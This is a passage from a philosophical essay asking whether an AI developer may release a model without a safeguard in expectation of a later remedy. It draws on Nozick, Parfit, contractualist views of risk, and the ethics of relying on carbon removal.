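The owners cannot defend themselves by citing a duty that later people would have only because of the pollution, just as someone who pushes a stranger into a pond cannot cite the lifeguard's duty to swim out. If anything, the owners must answer to those later people too. CLIC's *Rescuers*, part of a guide to Hong Kong law, describes a man who ignores warning signs, walks onto a frozen lake and falls through. He may owe a duty of care to the person who tries to pull him out, because his negligence created the danger. Engineers who have to defend against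 an old model would be in much the same position as that rescuer.

The cost of the clean-up, however, does affect the owners' duty. If people in forty years can remove the chemical for the price of a lunch, the pollution does less harm, so the duty is less stringent. Someone who defends deferral should therefore appeal to the low cost of the remedy, not to later people's duty to use it.

Generations can still share some work. In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh argues that people have special responsibilities to later generations because they bring them into existence, much as parents do to their children. Every generation has such duties to the next, so ideally each carries only a small part of the burden of securing a decent future. This seems right for maintaining a sea wall, but it does not permit one generation to make a hole in the wall and treat the repair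 as the next generation's share. Unruh also thinks that people cannot wait for later generations to do their part when a bad future could become locked in, such as a dystopia sustained by surveillance technology.

### When the victims pay for the defence

The staff in the release case expect the remedy to cost less than the safeguard, but they have not said who will pay for it. If the safeguard would cost the developer £5 million and the later defence would cost hospitals, banks and water companies £3 million, skipping the safeguard saves society £2 million overall. But the developer is £5 million better off, and the threatened organisations are £3 million worse off. This is a *risk transfer*, in which the developer avoids a cost by leaving a danger to others.

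The developer might reply that sensible organisations protect themselves against attacks anyway. One way to judge this reply is Nozick's (1974) tentative proposal, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that someone who harms another person owes compensation for how much worse off the act would have made a reasonably prudent victim. Suppose the poisoned well would do £1,000 of damage to a villager, and a £200 filter would reduce the damage to £50. A prudent villager would buy the filter and be £250 worse off, so the poisoner owes £250. If the villager carelessly does without a filter, the poisoner still owes £250 and the villager bears the other £750.

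On this account, the developer must pay for its victims' reasonable efforts to avoid damage, but not for damage they could reasonably have avoided. What counts as reasonable presumably depends on the victim's means. A large bank could buy a defensive AI system that a village clinic could not afford, and the clinic would not be careless for going without it.

The transfer is less unfair if the people who pay for the defence also benefit from the release. A hospital that uses the published model for free might save far more than it spends on defence, and it might well agree to the bargain if someone explained it. But other people will pay without receiving anything comparable, especially if they live after newer models have replaced this one.

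### When the developer promises the remedy

Now suppose the poisoner is a chemist who promises to invent the antidote herself and give it to the villagers for free. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position when they argue that they need smarter models to defend against dangerous AI. So are firms that emit carbon dioxide now and promise to remove it later. Promising to develop the remedy oneself is better than leaving it to somebody else, because the party that saves money by creating the danger also pays for the remedy.

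But the promise does not make the poisoning permissible. It could release the chemist from her duty not to poison the well only if the villagers agreed to the exchange, and she has not asked them. The promise instead gives her a second duty, to supply the antidote, and if the antidote never arrives, she will have broken both.

The promise may also discourage other people from acting. Life of the Law reports that American judges impose a duty to act on people who have already started to help. One good reason for such a rule is that other rescuers may stand back once someone has started helping. Similarly, a hospital that believes the developer is building a defence may not build its own. If the developer then fails to deliver, the hospital is worse off than if the developer had promised nothing.

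Nozick asks whether people violate the rights of others if they take risks without the money or insurance to cover them. He is reluctant to say that they always do, because many ordinary actions add some risk and a general ban would leave little freedom. A person with epilepsy, for example, might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Losing the right to drive would be a serious disadvantage, and Nozick considers whether the people made safer should compensate the driver. But he denies that anyone owes compensation to a person who is stopped from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a factory that is forbidden to use an efficient but very risky process. The release without the safeguard looks more like the factory's process. The developer would have to spend money and time on the safeguard, but it could carry on with its business.

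The developer also cannot keep an uninvented antidote in reserve, as an insurer can with money. Even if the developer set aside enough to pay for research, the research might fail. If the company intends to *sell* the defence, it has not promised to repair the harm. It would be making money from the villagers' need for an antidote, which makes the original wrong worse.

### When a remedy or compensation makes a risk acceptable

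People sometimes rely on others to remove a danger they have created, and nobody objects. A household can pour dirty water down the sink without poisoning the river because a treatment works removes the contaminants first. The works is already running, all the waste goes through it, and the household pays its share through its water bill. If every system that malicious users could attack already had an equally good defence, publishing the model would impose almost no risk.

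This holds only if the remedy is certain, cheap and complete. If the works often broke down, the household would be exposing people to its waste. If the works were very expensive and people downstream had to pay for them, the household would be shifting a burden onto them. A remedy that leaves some of the harm is not enough, since even a stranger whom the lifeguard is certain to save still ends up wet and frightened. The staff's forecast does not meet this last condition, because it allows for some damage in the first six years.

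A developer might say that the remaining risk is too small to matter, but Nozick finds no principled way for a theory of natural rights to set how large an expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) must be before an act violates someone's rights. On such a theory, even stealing a pin violates the owner's rights. He also notes that many acts can be dangerous together even if each is too unlikely to do harm to worry anyone. For instance, if each release had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, a hundred independent releases would have almost a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one.

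Compensation may make some larger risks permissible. Society could forbid a risky act, allow it if the risk-taker compensates everyone harmed, or allow it if the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Nozick thinks it is sometimes right to allow such an act and require compensation afterwards. The risk-taker may be unable to ask for consent because nobody can tell who the victims will be, and forbidding the act could mean giving up great benefits.

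This seems to suit the developer, since nobody can identify the victims of misuse several years in advance. But Nozick does not think that the impossibility of getting consent is enough to justify an act. He gives several reasons not to allow people to do whatever they like as long as they pay:

- Some injuries may be beyond compensation. A rule that permits an act only if the victims receive compensation would then in effect forbid it.
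- People fear some harms even if they know that they will be paid. Someone who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month and give him $2,000 will spend the month in dread, and so may many others whose arms stay intact.
- Compensation that leaves victims no worse off gives the whole gain to the risk-taker. If they had been able to negotiate beforehand, they might have asked for a share.
- The risk-taker may be unable to pay.

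Another possible justification, which Nozick takes from Charles Fried, is that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Each driver, for example, accepts some danger from other drivers in return for being allowed to endanger them. Such an agreement is roughly fair if everyone takes part on similar terms. Later people cannot take part, because people today impose risks on them and they can impose none in return.

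Compensation therefore works best for modest, repairable losses to people who are alive to receive it. If the worst likely misuse were petty fraud, a developer with a well-funded scheme for refunding victims might be justified in releasing its model without the safeguard. Its case would be much weaker if the misuse could kill people. It is harder to say whether a later rescue could cancel a wrong to people not yet born.

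### What developers, governments and citizens owe

Developers have the most demanding duty because they create the danger, and predicting that someone else will deal with it does not relieve them of that duty.

Governments mainly have a duty to protect people, so they resemble the lifeguard more than the passer-by. Miller notes that where people are likely to need rescuing, societies often assign the duty to paid professionals, as they should. Governments also have far more power than any private rescuer. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out that the United States federal government planned to spend roughly $6 trillion in 2022, and that institutions can shape what people are able to do long afterwards. They argue that the case for giving significant weight to the distant future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

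A government has to protect people from both AI harms and, say, floods, so it may take a probable remedy into account when it divides its budget between them. But it cannot assume that another government will act. Miller thinks that when several rescuers are present, they share the duty and must first work out who does what. Governments that could each restrict a dangerous model therefore have a duty to agree on who will do it. A government that publishes a dangerous model of its own has the same duty as any other developer.

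Most citizens are bystanders who can do little alone about a dangerous model. In Miller's example, a person who cannot swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless the swimmer helps someone who is drowning. Citizens have gentler ways to put pressure on a government, such as voting and reporting misuse, and they may leave most of the job to a competent regulator once one is at work. But a citizen who removes the safeguard from a published model and shares the result is no longer a bystander and has the same duties as a developer.

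## What is owed to the future people who bear the risk

If a factory poisons a lake and people start falling ill forty years later, many of the victims will have been born after the owners made their decision. Most people would say that the owners owed it to those victims not to poison the lake, which would make the duty a directed one. Philosophers have found this hard to explain, because those victims did not exist when the owners made the decision, and the decision may have affected who came to exist.

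Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, gives a reason to care whether the owners owe their duty to anyone or simply have it. People usually give the obligations they owe to one another priority over their other reasons for acting. If duties to people alive today are of this kind but duties concerning the future are not, it becomes easier to argue that present jobs should come before the climate of later centuries. A developer could similarly argue that its obligations to customers and investors come before a vaguer duty to make the future safer.

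### People who do not exist yet

Earl (2011), in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, sets out three claims that each look true but cannot all be true:

1. We have duties to future generations.
2. Future generations do not exist.
3. We can have a duty to someone only if that person exists.

Earl gives up the first. A parent has duties to a five-year-old daughter, including duties about how her life will go when she is eighty-five, because she exists now. But on Earl's view the parent has no duties to a granddaughter who may be alive in that same year, just as someone without sons has no duties to sons. Calling the granddaughter a potential person does not help. Someone under forty is potentially over seventy, but cannot yet claim a tax discount for people over seventy.

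The third claim seems to be the weak point. The tax example shows that people do not have the rights that come with a certain age until they reach it. But the parent only has to avoid doing things now that will hurt the granddaughter later, which does not require treating her as though she already existed. Suppose a builder puts rotten beams into a nursery, and ten years later the roof falls on a class of four-year-olds. The builder would have a poor defence in saying that none of the children had been born when the roof was finished.

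Someone who agrees with Earl can still say that the builder acted wrongly, since a duty might *concern* the children without the builder owing it *to* them. Such a duty would also be enough to condemn a reckless developer. But on this view nobody would have wronged the children, which would be an odd thing to tell their parents.

### Choices that affect who will exist

The other difficulty is the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a few months later would have had a different child. Large decisions change when people have children and with whom, so after a few generations the whole population may consist of people who would not otherwise have existed. Carey (2022), in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem*, explains that the problem arises when we combine this fact with two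 common beliefs. One is that harming people means making their lives go worse than they would otherwise have gone. The other is that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody.

In one of Parfit's cases, a community buries nuclear waste in a place that will be free of earthquakes for several centuries. The policy makes life somewhat more comfortable for the next hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. Their lives were worth living, and none of them would have existed if the community had chosen a safer policy, so it is hard to say whom the community harmed.

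A widely used AI model might affect which people are born, since it could change where people work and whom they meet. Its developer could then say that people born decades later have no grounds for complaint, even if they suffer from the model's misuse, because they would never have existed without its release. Few people would accept this argument, but it is not obvious where it goes wrong.

People who judge acts only by their outcomes have less trouble here, because they can say that a future with these victims is worse than one with different people who are unharmed. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reason from outcomes in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* and hold that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. But this approach gives the developer only a duty to make the future go well, not one owed to the people who will live in it.

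Kumar tries to keep the directed duty. He relies on *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists test a principle by considering *standpoints*, such as those of a patient or a pedestrian, and the reasons that people in those positions generally have, rather than the tastes of particular individuals. A driver who speeds down a street where a parent is teaching a child to ride a bicycle wrongs them both, even if the car misses them and the driver knows nothing about them. Similarly, people who will live near the buried waste have reason to object to it, whoever they turn out to be.

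According to Kumar, this also explains how the community can put at risk people whose existence depends on its choice. Risk depends on what the people deciding can know. For example, a doctor might tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid severe birth defects. If they ignore the advice, they put their child at risk, even if the child turns out to carry none of the dangerous mutations.

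Parfit anticipated a further objection. He imagined that his mother had knowingly conceived him with a condition that would shorten his life, when she could have waited and had a healthy child instead. He wrote that he would not regret her choice, and would waive any right it had violated. The victims of the earthquake might waive theirs too. Kumar answers that they cannot wholly regret the decision to bury the waste, since they owe their lives to it, but they can still blame the people who made it for caring too little about whoever came later. This seems right, since someone whose parents met because of a war can be glad to be alive and still condemn the people who started it.

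Not all contractualists accept this solution. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, distinguishes two readings of it. The reasons for objecting might belong to types of people, or to actual individuals who have them because they are of a certain type. Martin argues that each reading conflicts with central features of Scanlon's theory. The difficulty is understandable, because a developer could not justify itself to a type, and an actual individual might have to admit that the alternative was never to exist.

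Carey avoids the problem by looking for duties to people who are already alive. Today's children have an interest in being able, when they grow up, to raise children who have a good chance of a fully flourishing life. Carey calls this ability *Capacity X*. It matters even to people who never want children, because having the choice is valuable. If a policy will ruin living conditions for a distant generation, parents in that generation will lack Capacity X, so they will not flourish fully. But then *their* parents could not raise fully flourishing children either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the children alive today. Adults who adopt the policy therefore harm those children, whose identities are already settled.

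This chain looks fragile over twenty generations, since it is hard to believe that a remote descendant's fate makes a toddler's life worse now. The chain also breaks if somebody repairs the damage along the way, so on Carey's account a likely remedy would weaken the duty. But for many harms from AI the chain is short. A child who is five today may be raising a child in twenty-five years, and a regime that had used AI to seize power could easily still be in control by then. Carey accepts that obligations to later generations weaken as people become less able to foresee and affect what happens to those generations, but he denies that this justifies doing nothing about harms that people can already foresee and prevent.

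### Present rights for future people

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people who will live in the distant future already have rights. In his main example, the present generation knows that climate change will badly affect people in two thousand years, but chooses to spend its resources on trivial benefits for itself rather than on preventing the worst effects.

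Floris then supposes that a generation living a hundred years from now solves the problem, so that people living two thousand years from now escape the worst effects. In his view, the present generation has still wronged those distant people, because it did not give their claims proper weight when it made its choice.

This means that people who do not exist can have a complaint now. Floris rejects an alternative view, that they acquire rights only when they come into existence. On that view, today's polluters break a duty now but violate nobody's rights until later. Floris thinks this cannot explain how they wrong anyone at the time they pollute, whatever happens afterwards. He argues that future people already count as *expected persons*, meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist, no matter which individuals they will be. He compares them to the dead, who also do not exist but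 whose wishes people often feel bound to respect.

Expected persons do not have all the rights of present people. Floris doubts, for example, that they have a present right against being stigmatised, since an insult from ancient Rome would hardly damage anyone's self-respect today. The rights that they do have are also less stringent, other things being equal. He gives the following argument for this:

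1. Present people have moral status because they are persons. Future people have it now only because they are expected to be persons.
2. If one thing is valuable only for the sake of another, the other is more valuable. An opportunity to educate poor children, for instance, matters because of the education that may come of it.
3. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters.
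4. So present people now have a higher moral status than future people.

The difference in status between present and future people is temporary. Once future people exist, they will have the same status that present people have now, and a higher status than those who are still to come.

Even if future people have a lower status, their weightier interests can still take priority over those of present people. Many people think that animals have a lower status than humans, but would still reject causing an animal great pain to spare a human a very small one. Similarly, protecting people from the worst effects of climate change is more important than giving anyone trivial benefits. When equally weighty interests conflict, however, Floris gives priority to the present generation. In a revised version of his example, the same resources could instead feed people who are seriously undernourished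 now. Floris would feed them if their interest is as weighty as that of the people in two thousand years.

The second step of the argument may well be true of opportunities, but whether it supports the conclusion is less clear. Future people need protection for the lives they will lead as full persons, not for their present status as expected persons, and by Floris's own account those lives will matter as much as ours. Suppose the builder has to put the rotten beams into one of two identical nurseries, one opening tomorrow and the other in ten years. If the roofs are equally likely to fall on equally many children, it seems arbitrary to prefer endangering the later ones. Similarly, Greaves and colleagues think it clear that one should save two people from torture in a hundred years rather than one person from torture in ten years.

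Even if Floris is right, his view does not help the developer much in the release case. The developer wants to save money and time, while the victims of misuse might lose their lives. The lower stringency would probably matter only if the safeguard caused present people a similarly serious loss, and whether it would depends on how much they would gain from faster AI.

### When somebody else averts the harm

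If people in two thousand years have a complaint even though someone rescued them, Floris's story about the middle generation might seem to show that a future remedy makes no difference to what the developer owes in the release case.

But nothing in the story suggests that the present generation *expected* the rescue. It took its trivial benefits and was lucky. Similarly, a roofer who throws bricks into the street without looking wrongs the people who use it, even if it happens to be empty. A roofer who first closes the street and checks that it is empty does nothing wrong by throwing the bricks down.

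The present generation in Floris's example resembles the careless roofer. Floris says that the morality of an act should not depend on "unpredictable events beyond the control of present persons". That principle would not apply to a rescue that people could reliably foresee.

Suppose engineers are already building a machine that will restore the climate within fifty years. Its funding is secure, it will cost very little to run, and climate change will do no serious harm before it is ready. The present generation checks all this carefully, then spends its money on something else. It is hard to see how this wrongs the people of two thousand years from now, since the present generation gave their claims proper weight and found that they would be safe. Their case differs from that of a stranger pushed into a pond while a lifeguard watches, because the stranger still gets wet, while they would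 not notice anything.

The original example therefore shows that luck cannot excuse a reckless choice, but it does not show that a well-founded forecast leaves the duty just as stringent. By the same reasoning, if the machine unexpectedly fails, the present generation was unlucky rather than reckless.

The case for the release therefore depends on the evidence the staff have when they decide. If they have little reason then to expect a remedy, they cannot defend the release six years later by pointing out that one arrived.

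The middle generation may still have a complaint of its own, about the risk transfer, if restoring the climate costs it a great deal.

### How much a likely remedy weakens a complaint

Contractualists disagree about how to assess complaints about risk. On the *ex ante* view, they look at each person's prospects before anyone acts, so a complaint about a possible harm is weaker if the harm is less likely. On the *ex post* view, they consider the complaint of whoever will end up badly off, even if nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

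Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, who defended the ex ante view in 2015. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. On the ex ante view, the second vaccine is better, because a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is a smaller burden than certain paralysis. On the ex post view, the first is better, because about 1,000 children will die if all of them receive the second, and each will lose far more than the use of a leg.

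Suppose that misuse of the developer's model would expose a million people to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each. Many small groups would attack different targets, so the risks are independent, and about 1,000 people would die. If a remedy stopped nine attacks in ten, each person's risk would fall to one in 10,000. On the ex ante view, everyone's complaint against the release would then be a tenth as strong. On the ex post view, about 100 people would still die, and each would have lost just as much as if there had been no remedy. Contractualists compare individual complaints without adding them together, so on this view the strongest complaint against the release would be unchanged.

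Rüger argues that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces a bystander to choose which boxes the villain will fire at. One box is made of ordinary glass, and firing at it would kill the hostage inside. The alternative is to fire at the other 25, whose heavy glass would stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, the disfigured hostages would be at 9.5. If the bystander can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, contractualists agree that the bystander should choose the other 25.

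But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage then has an average prospect of about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box, and about 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, the bystander should let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this difference, and it does seem strange. Future people are always like the hostages in opaque boxes, since nobody today can tell which of them misuse will harm. A developer who adopts the ex ante view will therefore tend to see a number of deaths as a small risk to each of many people.

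The ex post view can be too strict. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If that possible death counted in full, no amount of convenience could justify the flights. Curran therefore discounts ex post complaints as well, according to the probability that *anyone* will suffer the harm.

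So it matters whether a remedy is likely to fail slightly or completely. Suppose a remedy has a 90 per cent chance of stopping every attack and a 10 per cent chance of stopping none. The expected number of deaths is 100, the same as if it reliably stopped nine attacks in ten. But in the first case probably nobody will die, so the complaints are much weaker on Curran's version of the ex post view.

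| Remedy | Each person's risk of death | Likely number of deaths | Strongest complaint ex ante (certain death = 1) | Strongest complaint ex post (certain death = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | 0.001 | About 1 |
| Reliably stops nine attacks in ten | 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 0.0001 | About 1 |
| Has a 90 per cent chance of stopping all attacks, otherwise stops none | 1 in 10,000 | Probably none, but about 1,000 if it fails | 0.0001 | About 0.1 |

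Curran uses this point against longtermism. A philanthropist can pay either for treatment that will save ten dying patients or for research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill all 100 million people in a country. It would save fifty lives on average, but either everyone dies or nobody does, and almost certainly nobody will. Each inhabitant's complaint is therefore extremely weak on both views, and Curran concludes that contractualists must favour the ten patients.

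Curran acknowledges in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that this conclusion has an awkward consequence. If a volcano had a 0.05 per cent chance of killing the ten million people in a city, contractualists would apparently have to treat one dying patient instead of protecting the city. Curran suggests that they might avoid this by judging whole programmes of disaster protection, which are much more likely to save somebody than any single project. They could also distinguish measures that work reliably if a disaster happens, such as earthquake-resistant buildings, from attempts to influence the distant future, which may have no effect.

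Both suggestions count against the developer. Its safeguard resembles an earthquake-resistant building, because it would make misuse much harder if anyone attempted it. Contractualists also judge general principles, so they would have to consider letting every developer leave out a safeguard whenever it was 90 per cent sure of a remedy. If twenty developers did so and each relied on a separate remedy, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one remedy failed. If all twenty relied on the same future AI, their remedies might all fail together.

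Curran is also writing about claims to be *helped*, and the philanthropist did not create the danger from AI. The alternative use of the money matters too, because a heavily discounted complaint about death can easily outweigh a company's complaint about a delay, though it may not outweigh the complaint of a patient who is certain to die.

Some contractualists look for a position between the two views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) defends discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by how likely a harm seems on the evidence. On this view, if the expected remedy could never have worked, for reasons nobody had discovered, the staff's confidence in it presumably would not count in their favour. *Contractualism and Compensation for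 Risk Impositions* (2025) objects that the ex ante view cannot explain why the people a risky practice eventually harms should be compensated.

On any of these views, a likely remedy can weaken future people's complaints, but none supports ignoring a complaint because the person who has it will live later. Looking only at averages also seems a mistake, because a remedy that will predictably miss some attacks leaves victims whose deaths the developer could have foreseen, even if it could not have known who they would be.

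### Agreeing to rely on the remedy

Future people cannot agree to rely on a remedy, ask what happens if it fails, or insist that the developer pay for it. A surgeon who performs a risky operation does no wrong, even if it goes badly, when the patient has agreed to it, but a developer cannot get that agreement from future people.

The developer might answer that future people would agree to the risk if they could. We sometimes accept this reasoning, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, but the surgeon acts in the patient's own interest. Predicting that later people will be glad to exist, and so will not complain, is a much weaker defence, for the reason Kumar gives about the buried waste.

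Frick's argument for the ex ante view is a better test. Rüger illustrates it with Ann, one of the million children. Suppose that life with a paralysed leg would be worth 8 to her, on a scale where full health is worth 10 and death 0. The risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for her, compared with 8 for the one that paralyses her leg. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Even if Ann died, those who chose it could honestly say that they had chosen what was best for her, given what they knew.

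The staff cannot say this about the release. A guardian who cared only about a girl to be born next year would choose the safeguard, unless the girl would lose a great deal from the delay. If the developer fits the safeguard, she can still benefit from the model, though a little later, and she is in less danger. If it does not, she depends on a remedy that may not arrive, while the company keeps the money. A more likely remedy would make the guardian less worried, but would not be a reason to prefer the release.

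The answer could be different if the company spent the savings on something that protected her better than the safeguard would. But then the company would have to spend the money that way, and it could not claim her agreement to any other use.

### People who are alive already

Most of the people who will be alive in six years, when the staff expect their remedy, are alive today, which avoids several of the difficulties. Earl accepts that we have duties to people who exist now, including duties about what will happen to them decades later. The release cannot affect whether they come into existence, so it can make their lives worse in the ordinary sense. Floris's reason for giving future people less stringent rights does not apply to them either, and their rights are as stringent as those of the developer's customers.

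In principle, they could also consent. The developer could publish its test results and say how confident it is in the remedy. People could then object, ask their government to intervene or prepare to defend themselves. In practice, the developer could not get everyone's agreement, and a majority vote would not count as consent from the rest. Young children could not consent. But if the developer withholds its results, it cannot treat the public's silence as permission.

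Being alive now does not strengthen a person's complaint about a small risk. Curran's example of an AI catastrophe concerns people alive now who could die in it, and their complaints are weak because the research would make little difference to their chances of survival. A remedy that is likely to protect everyone equally weakens the complaints of present and future people in the same proportion.

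But the staff's remedy would not protect everyone equally, because it would arrive only after six years. Nearly everyone at risk before then is alive today, and the forecast does not weaken their complaints.

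## How reliance on later remedies has been judged for climate and nuclear waste

Governments face a similar choice about climate change. They can cut carbon dioxide emissions quickly, or they can cut more slowly and expect later people to remove the excess from the air. Cutting more slowly is a form of deferral, and carbon removal is the remedy. Philosophers have examined this plan closely, and courts have had to decide how far a government may rely on protection it has not yet provided.

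Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to keep global warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. *The ethics of negative emissions* (Lenzi, 2018) reports that about 87 per cent of the 2°C scenarios used by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and all of the 1.5°C scenarios included carbon removal. In such scenarios the world often exceeds its *carbon budget*, the total it can emit while staying within the temperature limit, and removes the excess later. Climate scientists call this an *overshoot*.

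The scenarios rely mostly on a technique called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Farmers grow crops, which absorb carbon dioxide from the air. Power stations burn the crops for energy, capture the carbon dioxide this releases and store it underground.

### Three arguments against counting on carbon removal

In *Climate dreaming*, Shue (2017) argues that the prospect of carbon removal does not justify cutting emissions less now, partly because nobody has shown that it can work on the necessary scale. Lenzi cites an estimate that removing 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year with this technique would take 380 to 700 million hectares of land, which critics compare to one or two times the area of India. Only one facility using the technique was operating at the time.

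Even if growing crops to remove carbon from the air worked, it might do too much harm. The crops need land and water that farmers could use to grow food, so food prices might rise and poor people might go hungry. After a large overshoot, later generations might lose food whether they used farmland to remove the carbon or left the carbon in the air and let the changing climate ruin their harvests. *Climate dreaming* calls this a forced choice between two terrible alternatives and says people should never knowingly help to create such a choice.

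Engineers could in principle answer this argument by building enough facilities without damaging the food supply, but Shue's other two arguments would still apply.

Shue thinks that governments transfer risk unjustly when they cut emissions too slowly. People alive now save some money and effort, and poorer people in the future suffer if carbon removal fails. This gamble is similar to accepting £750 to put a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers to a sleeping person's head and pull the trigger. You would probably win the money, but the sleeper bears all the risk, gets none of the reward, stands to lose far more than you could gain, and has not agreed to take part. On this view, the gamble is unjust even if it turns out well.

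The revolver example makes the question look simpler than it is, because a one-in-six chance of killing someone is enormous, while most people accept the tiny risks that drivers impose on one another. Transferring risk to others is therefore most clearly wrong when the risk is considerable and the gain either is small or goes to people who could easily do without it.

Shue's last point is that even if carbon removal works, some effects of high emissions are irreversible, at least for many centuries, so later generations cannot undo them by removing the carbon. *Climate dreaming* therefore rejects the common claim that carbon removal will "buy time" for slower emissions cuts.

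Lenzi replies that this depends on where the climate's *tipping points* are, the thresholds beyond which a change such as the melting of an ice sheet continues by itself. If they are fairly high, carbon removal might provide more time after all. But nobody knows exactly where they are, and an overshoot does damage even if it doesn't reach one. Bourban points out in *Overshoot and Recover?* that the extra carbon dioxide warms the planet for as long as it stays in the air. Removing a tonne of it also lowers the amount in the atmosphere by less than emitting a tonne raises it, so later people would have to remove more than earlier people emitted.

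The last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster itself. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, gives the example of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2014, scientists reported that its collapse had become irreversible, although most of it would probably take place over the next two or three hundred years. The chance to stop it had passed before most people realised what was happening. Shue argues that people ought to act promptly, even if they cannot say how probable a disaster is, when three conditions hold together:

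- The losses could be massive.
- People understand well how the losses would come about, and the conditions for them are building up.
- Prevention would not cost too much.

In the release case, the developer chooses the release date, so it can easily tell when the last chance to fit the safeguard will pass. The second condition probably holds too, given the developer's own test results. If the misuse could also kill a great many people and the developer can afford the safeguard, Shue's principle requires the developer to fit it, even if the staff cannot quantify the risk.

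### How much deferral is too much

Lenzi takes these worries seriously but argues that carbon removal can be part of a just policy. Cutting emissions may no longer be enough to keep warming to 1.5°C, in which case refusing to remove carbon would leave later people with a worse climate. Slower cuts might also help poor countries escape extreme poverty, and the people who gained would then be unlike the gambler who wants £750.

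Lenzi examines when relying on carbon removal becomes unjust by comparing three of the standard scenarios climate researchers use for how the world might develop this century.

In the most alarming scenario, countries burn fossil fuels freely and have no effective climate policy for most of the century. Limiting warming to 2°C would still be technically possible, but only by removing carbon on an almost incredible scale. Later generations would have to attempt this or give up the target.

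In another scenario, the world becomes much more unequal, and emissions cuts proceed very slowly until mid-century. Powerful elites then decide how to remove the carbon and can leave the side effects to people who have no say. By 2100, emitters pay more than $2,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would make food seven times as expensive.

In the most hopeful scenario, countries cooperate and cut emissions early. They may still need some carbon removal, but so little that forest area could grow by 63 million hectares. Early carbon pricing would also encourage companies to develop better and cheaper carbon removal, so precaution now would make the later remedy more likely.

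Lenzi concludes that carbon removal can be valuable or "an unjust gamble against the future", depending especially on how much people defer emissions cuts. On this view, governments should use it only in addition to ambitious cuts, never as a substitute. Shue's position is similar, since Shue objects to removing carbon *instead of* cutting emissions. If the developer fits the safeguard and also pays for research on a later defence, neither philosopher's argument gives much reason to object. The staff, however, are proposing the research as a substitute for the safeguard.

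Bourban is less willing than Lenzi to accept that large-scale carbon removal has become necessary. Several studies suggest that countries could still keep warming well below 2°C with little or no removal by combining renewable electricity, changes in how people eat and travel, and slower population growth. Bourban therefore thinks that countries have a duty to avoid an overshoot or keep it as small as possible. This would require more spending in the next few decades, but one study that Bourban cites found that the economy would gain in the long run, even without counting the climate damage avoided, so later removal may look cheaper than avoiding an overshoot only to people who won't have to pay for it.

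### Whether a remedy tempts people to do less

A government that expects carbon removal to become available may cut emissions more slowly than it could. Bourban calls this the *substitution problem* and notes that it can arise even if carbon removal doesn't work or doesn't exist, as long as people believe it will be cheaper than cutting emissions.

The evidence that the prospect of later remedies delays emissions cuts is mixed. Lenzi reports that telling members of the public about *geoengineering*, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, seemed to have no effect on their support for cuts or even to increase it, though the public doesn't set climate policy. Bourban describes a study of the European Union's climate policy that found no clear case in which the prospect of carbon removal had delayed cuts, but warned that officials had already missed important chances to prevent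 such delays.

The computer models that governments consult automatically substitute later carbon removal for earlier emissions cuts, because they are built to find the cheapest way to meet a target over the whole century. In one comparison, leaving carbon removal out of the models added 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the cuts required by 2030. A model of the developer's budget could have the same effect. If the staff assume that a cheap defence will be available in six years, skipping the safeguard will come out as the cheaper option, and the result may look like a neutral calculation.

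The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the wider pattern *intergenerational buck-passing*. One generation benefits from its actions and leaves many of the burdens to the next, which cannot object in time. People who are tempted to do this but don't want to think badly of themselves may accept weak arguments that seem to permit it. *Climate dreaming* recounts Gardiner's example from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, in which John Dashwood has promised his dying father to help his stepmother and half-sisters. He first plans to give the sisters £3,000, but he and his wife gradually persuade each other that he owes little more than presents of fish and game, and he still believes he has kept his promise.

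This is a reason to be suspicious of arguments for owing less when they come from people who would benefit. Such arguments can still be right. Dashwood might have been right to keep his money if the sisters had inherited a fortune from someone else. The staff in the release case are sincere, and so, in a way, is Dashwood. The staff could guard against self-serving reasoning by asking someone who gains nothing from an early release to check their forecast.

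### Arming the future

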